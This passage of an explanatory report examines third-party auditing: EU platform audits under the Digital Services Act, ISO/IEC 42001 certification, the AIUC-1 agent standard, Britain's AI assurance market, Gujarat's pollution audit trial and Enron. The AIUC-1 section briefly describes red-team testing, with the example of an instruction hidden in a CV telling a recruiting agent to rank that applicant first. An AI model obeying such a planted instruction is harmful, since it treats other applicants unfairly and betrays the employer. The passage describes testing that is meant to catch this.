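|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
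| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook, Instagram) |
| Opinions on single obligations that were negative | 11% | 6% |

Some accounts put the first round's negative reports at 18 because, according to an article in Compact, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. That appears to include the two reports with no overall opinion. Two more platforms, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, should have reported in the second round but had published nothing by December 2025. As of 1 December 2026, some companies had still not published their third-round documents.

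A platform generally gets a negative overall opinion if it fails even one obligation, so the overall opinions look damning but contain little information. The opinions on individual obligations are more useful. Platforms appear to have improved on these, with the share of positive opinions rising from 72% to 79% and the share of negative ones falling by almost half.

Part of that fall may come from auditors withholding opinions rather than from platforms improving. KPMG's percentages add up to 100 without the withheld opinions. Suppose auditors give 100 opinions, of which 11 are negative. If they withhold five of the negative ones the next year and nothing else changes, the negative share drops to 6 out of 95, or about 6%. Withholding probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since auditors withheld an opinion on the duty to reduce risks for four platforms in both years. But four new platforms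 also joined the sample, so the two years aren't strictly comparable.

Auditors were toughest where the Act is specific. In late 2025, they gave 9 of 21 platforms a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content. On the much vaguer duty to reduce systemic risks, they gave only 2 of 23 platforms a negative opinion and rated 10 "positive with comments".

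Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round but the highest share of any platform in the second, at 23%. However, its auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each one to every obligation in the article, so a single negative opinion could count several times.

### FTI's audit of X

FTI's first report on X is the best known of the audits because it was the only one in its round to reach a negative conclusion on the risk duties. The Act lists what a platform must consider when assessing its risks, including its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data. According to Albert, FTI checked X's assessment against the list and found basic gaps on all four. When FTI asked about data, X said a separate assessment existed but never produced it.

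FTI also disagreed with X about X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a protection against risk. It had not considered whether leaving the posts up created risk, which FTI expected it to do.

FTI declined to give an opinion on one duty, which requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments so that regulators can ask for them. FTI could not verify that X had kept the documents or, in some cases, had ever created them. Every other auditor passed its client on this duty, which is among the easiest to check.

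The report was harsh, but mostly about paperwork. It showed that X had not properly analysed how its algorithms affected the spread of illegal or harmful material, which is different from measuring that spread. A platform with thorough documentation could have done better in the same audit even if its algorithms were harmful.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties. It said that the Commission was already investigating it, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a large accounting firm.

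BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases not to give an opinion on an obligation if the Commission is investigating the platform over it. BDO followed this advice in its report on X. It gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations.

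The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. This isn't very persuasive, because an auditor's opinion only ever rests on the evidence the auditor has gathered, and the Act gives auditors wide access to gather more. Albert suspects that the firms are really worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Auditors now tend to withhold opinions where the Commission's suspicions are strongest. In the first round, they did so on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has questioned whether the Act allows this, but by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the point.

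Albert asks whether the switch to BDO amounts to "audit capture". X was entitled to change auditors, and other EU rules require companies to do so periodically. Still, X received a bad report, rejected it, and the next year had an auditor whose policy was to say nothing on the same points.

### Who decides what compliance means

Hiring audits had the crude four-fifths rule, but no comparable figure exists for how carefully a platform should assess its effect on elections. The delegated regulation instead has the platform propose the benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor who considers a benchmark inadequate can comment on it, which makes the opinion "positive with comments" rather than negative.

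Terzis and colleagues call the likely result "benchmark-as-we-go". Suppose a platform must handle complaints "in a timely manner" and proposes ten days as its benchmark. The auditor passes the platform but comments that other clients manage seven. The platform adopts seven the following year, other auditors hear of it, and seven days soon becomes the accepted meaning of "timely". Seven days may be a good benchmark, but the platforms and their auditors chose it without involving the regulator or anyone who had complained.

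A platform must assess its risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after the Commission opened a case over it. In the first audit reports, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search avoided the question of whether their clients had launched anything that needed such an assessment. They instead recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when to do one, which left the platforms to define "critical impact" for themselves.

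Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, want researchers, journalists and campaign groups to have access to platforms' data so that people the platforms haven't hired can check them too. The Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data, but the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025.

Accounting firms gave most of the first 19 platforms negative opinions, which suggests that they were not afraid of their clients. In New York, by comparison, Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor with no published failures. One platform failed in 2025 over infinite scrolling and time-limited offers, which are central to how some shopping and social media sites make money. Most of the negative opinions, though, concerned late notices, missing data and incomplete reports. A company can fix those problems fairly cheaply, so these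 opinions are weak evidence that an auditor would condemn a practice its client's business depends on.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, which most platforms used as a benchmark in their 2026 assessments. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Commission had an open case against Pornhub when FTI gave its first negative opinion, so an open case evidently doesn't prevent an auditor from giving one.

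### Audit opinions beside the Commission's decisions

The European Commission's own investigations also limit what platforms and auditors can agree between themselves. The Commission publishes a list of its actions against each platform, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Service | Auditors' opinions | Commission's actions |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2024: negative on risk duties. 2025: no negative on any single duty, some withheld | Fined €120 million, December 2025 |
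| AliExpress | 2024: withheld on risk duties | Fined €550 million, July 2026 |
| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | Fined €200 million, May 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 2024: withheld on risk duties. 2025: no overall opinion | Several preliminary findings of breach since October 2025 |
| TikTok | 2024: withheld on risk duties | Five sets of preliminary findings since May 2025 |
| Pornhub | 2025 and 2026: negative on protecting minors | Preliminary findings, March 2026 |
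| Stripchat | 2025: positive on everything | Preliminary findings, March 2026 |
| Snapchat | 2025: no negatives | Investigation opened, March 2026 |
| Wikipedia | 2025: highest share of negatives | None listed |

On 26 March 2026, the Commission opened a case against Snapchat and announced preliminary findings against Stripchat, the two platforms with the best audit results in 2025. Wikipedia, which had the highest share of negative opinions, has faced no enforcement action. Pornhub is the clearest case of an auditor and the Commission reaching similar conclusions.

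The 2025 audit opinions were a poor guide to where the Commission would act next, but this doesn't prove that the auditors were wrong. The Commission chooses its targets, while an auditor has to cover every obligation, and the two may have looked at different periods. The Commission can also open a case without having found a breach, and a platform can overturn preliminary findings.

An audit can add little once a case is open, as the X fine shows. The Commission fined X partly because its public database of advertisements lacked essential information and was hard to use. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) records that X later agreed to a plan to improve its transparency and researchers' access to its data. In the round of audits published days before the fine, no auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on researchers'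 access, and the auditors of several social media platforms said they could not reach a conclusion.

Meta's case is the most telling because it concerns the quality of a risk assessment, which the auditors are supposed to judge. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accused the company of failing to assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Users had seen these advertisements billions of times. Meta had identified the risk in its first four yearly assessments, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged. EY had withheld its opinion on Meta's risk duties in the first round of audits because the Commission was investigating. The Commission said its evidence included outside research, Meta's replies to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian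 regulators, but it did not mention the audits.

The Commission will soon supervise a new kind of company in this way. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine, so OpenAI will have to assess the chatbot's systemic risks and pay an auditor to judge the assessment. Google has already added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to the risks in its 2026 assessment. ChatGPT's auditor will have to decide how well OpenAI has assessed such risks, starting from benchmarks that OpenAI proposes.

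## Standards, accredited certificates and Britain's assurance market

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. A published standard should prevent this, because someone else writes the criteria in advance and every auditor works from the same text. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to manage its AI work.

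### How a company gets an ISO certificate

An international committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The committee's members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), and each country has one vote. These bodies nominate the experts who draft the text, many of whom come from technology companies and consultancies.

Suppose Pellworth, the invented seller of hiring software, wants a certificate because a big customer has asked for one. ISO doesn't issue certificates, so Pellworth chooses and pays a certifier. Pellworth first decides what the certificate will cover. It might include the ranking software and leave out a new chatbot that interviews applicants. It also works through the standard's list of controls, such as assessing how an AI system affects people, and records which it has adopted and why it left out the rest.

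The certifier's auditors read these documents to see whether Pellworth is ready. They then interview staff and sample the records to check whether Pellworth does what the documents describe. Pellworth must correct any serious failing before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

An accreditation body checks the certifier. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and in the United States it is often the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). The accreditor examines the certifier's procedures and its staff's qualifications, and watches its auditors at work. The general rules for certifiers, which are much older than the AI standard, forbid them to approve a management system within two years of advising on it. That is twice the gap that the Digital Services Act requires. ISO/IEC 42006, published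 in July 2025, adds rules for AI, including how much time auditors must spend and what they must know about the technology. These rules make it harder for a certifier to send someone who has only audited information security.

Accredited certificates are still quite new. ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American accounting firm that received its own in May 2025. Both accreditations were granted before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. UKAS was still running a pilot in September 2025, according to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). More accounting firms have since been accredited, including Aprio in July 2026, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

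Pellworth still pays the firm that assesses it, so accreditation doesn't end the auditee-pays model. But an accreditation body oversees that firm, can withdraw the firm's accreditation, and has no reason to want Pellworth's business. New York's bias auditors have no equivalent oversight.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate shows that Pellworth's management system meets the standard, but not how the software treats applicants. Brown points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that an audit of the management system won't detect a biased hiring model.

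The people who do this work are often scathing about ISO/IEC 42001. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training for *Going pro?*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Many of them said the standard checks whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that a standard was of little use if you could "build a Walmart between the two". Others found it so general that two assurance firms in the same industry might interpret it differently.

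These are good reasons for a customer not to rely on the certificate alone, but it has some value. DSIT's roadmap notes that auditors often struggle to get information because companies haven't kept proper records of their AI systems. If Pellworth has a working management system, it should at least know which version of the model each customer used and who approved it. A later audit of the software itself would then be cheaper and could be more thorough.

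Such an audit would need criteria for the software's behaviour. Brown, who works for the auditing firm BABL AI, argues that the accounting profession has already solved the rest of the problem with ISAE 3000, its international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. ISAE 3000 sets out who is responsible for the thing under examination, who measures it, who commissions the work, who gives the opinion and who relies on it. It also requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim "Pellworth's software is fair" fails this test, but "At each customer's actual cut-off, the impact ratio for women was at least 0.80 last year" might pass.

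The European Commission modelled its platform audits on ISAE 3000, after lobbying by BABL AI and others. According to Brown, the big accounting firms handled questions about procedure well but had far more trouble assessing how algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to invent its own.

Writing criteria is harder when a system can answer the same question differently each time, and auditors have no settled rule for how many tests are enough. If an auditor puts 300 typical requests to a chatbot and gets no harmful answers, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below 1%. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 harmful answers daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, and auditors can't determine it from ISAE 3000.

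BABL AI sells the kind of audit that Brown recommends, but he is right that most customers need an opinion on the product as well as a certificate for the management system.

### Europe's AI Act and the developers who check themselves

Standards carry more legal weight under the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act states its requirements broadly, and the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to specify them in detail. A company that follows the resulting standards is presumed to comply with the law. Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create this presumption, so the bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, is writing a separate standard for quality management.

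The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. Companies would therefore have had no official standard to follow when the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

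Even then, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems. Apart from those regulated products, the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including employment, education and essential services such as credit, the developer carries out the "conformity assessment" without any outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, it may do so if it has followed the official standards in full. Pellworth would therefore test its own software, write up the evidence and declare that it complied. A regulator could challenge the declaration later, but no auditor would have to see it first. The wording of the standard therefore matters a great deal, because the developer may well be the only one to interpret it.

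Critics say that the developers also write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 members of JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. That majority depends on counting consultants, who may have worked for governments as well as technology firms. A head count is also a rough guide to influence. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, which limits what a company can gain from having many members on the committee, but a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, which a small charity usually can't afford.

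The companies' defence is that their employees know how the systems work. This is a serious argument because a committee without them could easily write a standard that nobody can test, and vagueness was the main complaint about ISO/IEC 42001 among the auditors in *Going pro?*. But a committee can get expert advice without giving the experts' employers most of the seats. Other groups are self-interested too. Groves and colleagues found little agreement on who should set standards, and interviewees from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to do it.

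### Auditors' associations

Some auditors have written their own rules. The non-profit ForHumanity, whose head dismissed the HireVue and pymetrics audits as consulting, develops audit schemes for particular AI laws and certifies people to carry them out. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way of recognising training courses. BABL AI and ISACA, an association for information technology auditors, also certify auditors.

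These certificates are awarded to individuals, so they may show that Pellworth's auditor knows how to draw a sample, but not that she drew a good one at Pellworth. The public is unlikely to distinguish between a certified auditor, a certified company and a certified product. In one British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before they went on sale.

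The associations depend less on AI developers than a standards committee full of developers' employees would, but any group that sells training benefits from rules that make the training necessary. DSIT found the quality of the available certificates hard to judge, and in September 2025 it reported that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

Interviewees in *Going pro?* also had doubts, although nearly all favoured some form of certification. One with a stake in certification admitted that some certificates "just look nice" and that it was hard to know which. Experienced auditors may not bother to get one, so a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is new to the job. Skills also date quickly. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier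 generative models. Groves and colleagues therefore recommended separate tracks for different kinds of work.

Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified auditors who broke professional norms. Such enforcement is probably the most important thing missing, because an association can expel a member, but the expelled member can keep working wherever the law lets anyone call themselves an AI auditor.

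### A standard with an insurer behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, according to Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. Former Anthropic employees founded AIUC, which developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

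AIUC-1 covers some of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out, because its assessors test the agent itself. They put it through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and repeat the tests at least every quarter, according to a press release from Fieldguide (2026), a certified company that makes AI for auditors. If Pellworth sold a recruiting agent, a tester might hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to put that applicant first. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, which suits such a fast-changing technology but means that certificates issued a year apart may not mean the same thing.

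Insurance gives AIUC a reason to test strictly, since lenient testing would lead to expensive claims. But AIUC also gains from selling certificates and getting more companies to adopt its standard, which could be easier if its tests were lenient. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how much of the insurance risk AIUC keeps rather than passing to other insurers.

Company employees dominate this standard far more than they do JTC 21. The AIUC-1 Consortium helps to shape it and consists of more than 250 security chiefs from large American companies, according to KPMG. Most of their employers presumably buy AI agents, though, and a bank's head of security has good reason to want a demanding test. KPMG's position is more awkward, because it has had one of its agents certified and is joining the consortium. An AIUC co-founder also spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship"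 between the two firms. If that means KPMG will assess other companies, it will be helping to write a standard that it uses to assess others and that its own agent is certified under.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced that they would offer AIUC-1 certification together with an older product, the SOC 2 examination. They called the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Under SOC 2, a licensed accountant uses AICPA criteria to examine an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Companies that buy software often ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign.

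The combination makes sense, although "comprehensive" is the seller's description. The accountant examines how the company controls its systems, and the technical tester examines what the agent does under attack. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments, welcomed the quarterly retesting but warned that better methods can't guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent.

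The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). More firms are also becoming assessors, including Sensiba (2026), which announced its full accreditation for AIUC-1 in November. Customers should ask who grants this accreditation, because an accreditor that also owned the standard would gain from every certificate sold. Almost everything public about AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell or hold the certificate. AIUC could eventually provide better evidence by publishing whether certified agents lead to fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones.

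### How big is Britain's market?

The British government sees AI assurance both as a way to build trust in AI and as a valuable industry in its own right. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance goods or services, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, what firms produce minus what they buy in).

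DSIT counted a much broader group than Brundage and colleagues, who found a few hundred people testing the leading models worldwide. Its total covers advice, training and software tools as well as audits. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms such as consultancies, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The specialised firms, most of them small, accounted for £360 million of the £1.01 billion.

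The estimates came from the consultancy Frontier Economics. DSIT combined them with an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior leaders, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. A precise figure such as 12,572 is less certain than it looks, since DSIT could only place London's share of the suppliers between 47% and 69%. DSIT also reported that the number of specialised firms had risen to 84, from 17 in a 2023 study of the whole AI sector, but some of that growth may reflect a closer search. The 2025 roadmap gives the number of firms as "over 524" in one place and 161 in another, without explaining the difference.

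Official forecasts vary even more. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* put the market at £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, which implies about 18% a year. The roadmap raised this to £18.8 billion, or about 30% a year, if Britain removed the barriers to widespread use of AI. Neither figure helps much in judging whether the audits are any good, because a market full of lenient auditors could grow just as large.

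### Britain's plan to improve quality

DSIT acknowledged in its roadmap that the quality of assurance services was unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report that found up to 38% of AI governance tools might use harmful metrics. The department considered three ways to help customers identify a good supplier.

| Option | What an outside body would approve | DSIT's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
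| Professionalisation | Individual practitioners | The necessary skills, courses and qualifications aren't settled |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Slow and costly, and it could suggest agreement on methods where none exists |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Few standards to accredit against, and very varied services |

DSIT chose professionalisation as the most promising near-term option. On process certification, it pointed to cybersecurity, where approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average and many firms gave up because of the price. Assurance firms also tend to combine several methods for each client, so a mark for one method might cover only a small part of a job.

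The choice is understandable but cautious. Qualifications would help customers avoid incompetent auditors, but they would do less about a competent auditor who agrees to a narrow scope or picks the rows of data that make a client look good. One New York auditor said that picking rows this way was easy. The roadmap's four barriers are quality, skills, access to information and innovation. They don't include payment by the auditee, a problem that would remain even if every auditor in Britain had a certificate.

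The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for information technology, leads the group, which will run for one year at first. The group's first tasks, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later.

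The founding members are BCS, UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. None is an AI developer. Companies give their views through an advisory group under the trade association techUK, which promised in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) to make industry's voice central to the work. This is a better balance than a committee with a corporate majority, but several members still have something to gain. BSI sells an algorithm-testing service, UKAS accredits certifiers, and the head of BCS hopes that the new profession will eventually hold "world-class registrations and certifications", which BCS might well provide. Lara Groves, whose study found organisations recommending themselves for this kind of job, is working on the consortium for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

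DSIT has been slower to provide the money. The roadmap promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. In July the OECD's description of the scheme, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still described the spending as yet to come. The programme for a later industry summit, techUK's *One year on*, included a session on what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The full £11 million is only about 1% of the market's estimated annual value.

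### Why so few companies buy

Better auditors won't help much if companies don't hire them. In DSIT's survey, most business leaders had heard of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), but fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Companies that bought assurance mostly wanted to protect their reputations. In the focus groups, members of the public said they looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark. This gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest mark that people will recognise.

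The Partnership on AI, a body founded by technology companies, reached similar conclusions in its report *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, which Wahl (2026) summarises in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*. The Partnership found that the three forces that could make companies pay for outside assurance, namely commercial advantage, regulation and liability, are all too weak. Many companies don't understand the risks of their AI or know that they can hire someone to check it. Others are waiting to see what the law will require, worry about showing outsiders their models, or think their own experts are enough.

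Wahl works for Armilla, an AI insurer whose head of distribution took part in the workshop behind the report, so he is most interested in its proposals on insurance. If insurers charged less for systems that had passed an independent assessment, more companies would pay for one, and the results would help insurers set their prices. But most existing policies don't mention AI, and insurers can't yet measure the risk well enough to know what discount an audit deserves. They need good assessments before they can offer the discounts that would create demand for assessments.

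Wahl also expects the AI Act's compulsory conformity assessments to create "hard demand". This may be true for makers of medical devices. However, Pellworth and most other developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, so they may need consultants to help with the paperwork, but the law does not require them to hire an independent auditor.

Groves and colleagues are more hopeful about commercial pressure and give the example of Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent. Safety became a selling point, and legislation followed. But Britain didn't make drivers wear belts until 1983, so commercial pressure worked slowly and wasn't enough without legislation. The comparison is also generous to AI companies, because people who buy safer cars protect themselves, while an employer that buys fairer hiring software mostly protects other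 people. Frontier Economics lists this kind of spillover among the reasons the assurance market is smaller than it should be.

The Partnership recommends that governments favour suppliers with independent assurance now and require it once the market is ready. This may be the most practical remedy in its report, because a government can do this for its own purchases without regulating the whole industry. It would still have to choose what to ask for. If a city council wanted Pellworth's software and asked only for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Pellworth could supply one without revealing how many women its software had turned down.

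## Pollution audits in Gujarat and financial audits after Enron

Most AI auditors and certifiers are paid by the organisation they check. The AI industry offers little evidence on whether this changes what they report, because nobody has run the same audits under two payment systems. Economists ran such a test on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, starting in 2009. American accounting provides a second, less clear case, since Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002 but left companies paying them.

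### How Gujarat's auditors worked before the trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court made yearly audits compulsory for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. The Board could close a plant that failed to file an audit report.

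Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

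### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
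- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these rechecks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

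Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how much those plants' auditors were lying.

The auditors often lied about their readings. The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose a number like 140, which passes without looking suspiciously low.

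Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, but the true figure was 56%. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms signing up for the new system. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

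About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, gives this as a 28% reduction. The drop came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

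The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the Board's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board warned of closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They also estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they describe these figures as tentative.

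### Four changes at once

The trial shows that the whole package worked. It can't show how much the payment method contributed, because every plant in the new system got the random assignment, the central pool and the rechecks together.

Two findings suggest that checking the auditors mattered a lot, although neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but only at plants under the new system. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system.

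The changes also depended on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford the laboratory tests. If the fee is higher but there are no rechecks, the auditor might just keep the extra money.

People who cite the trial in debates about AI tend to leave out these complications. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, discusses what AI can learn from other kinds of audit. It summarises the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid for them, which was one of the trial's four changes.

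### Gujarat after the trial

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*.

*Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, covers 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the plant's total emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. Some readings didn't match the Board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The public couldn't see the audit reports. The national auditor concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

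This doesn't overturn the trial, because the 26 reports came from power stations, refineries and other industrial sites, with no comparison group. Several of the complaints also concern calculations that the Board had never asked auditors to do. But the Board had lost much of its capacity to supervise. The number of permits it had granted grew 3.5-fold between 2008 and 2020, and in 2018 the state abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts. By contrast, researchers had paid close attention throughout the two-year trial.

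India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment into national rules for environmental audits, although one clause still refers to audits assigned by a project's owner. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that the payment method can create.

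### Arthur Andersen's work for Enron

The energy company Enron, the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. It had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, partly through deals kept off its books. Its outside auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) criticised Enron's directors for letting Andersen sell the company consulting and internal auditing while it was also the outside auditor.

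Accounts of the consulting income differ. Multinational Monitor's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?* puts it at $27 million, which Enron had to disclose. The business magazine CFO mentions $100 million a year, but this may be a garbled forecast. According to Fox News (2015), people at Andersen met in February 2001 and estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They also discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. They decided they could manage the risks, and Andersen kept the client.

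Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the money had mattered. He said on television that Enron brought in "a fraction of 1 percent" of the fees of a $10 billion firm, and that Enron had failed because its business had failed. His arithmetic was about right, and it shows a weakness in rules that apply only when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. Enron's share was far below that threshold, but the partner in charge of the account could have lost most of his work if Enron had left.

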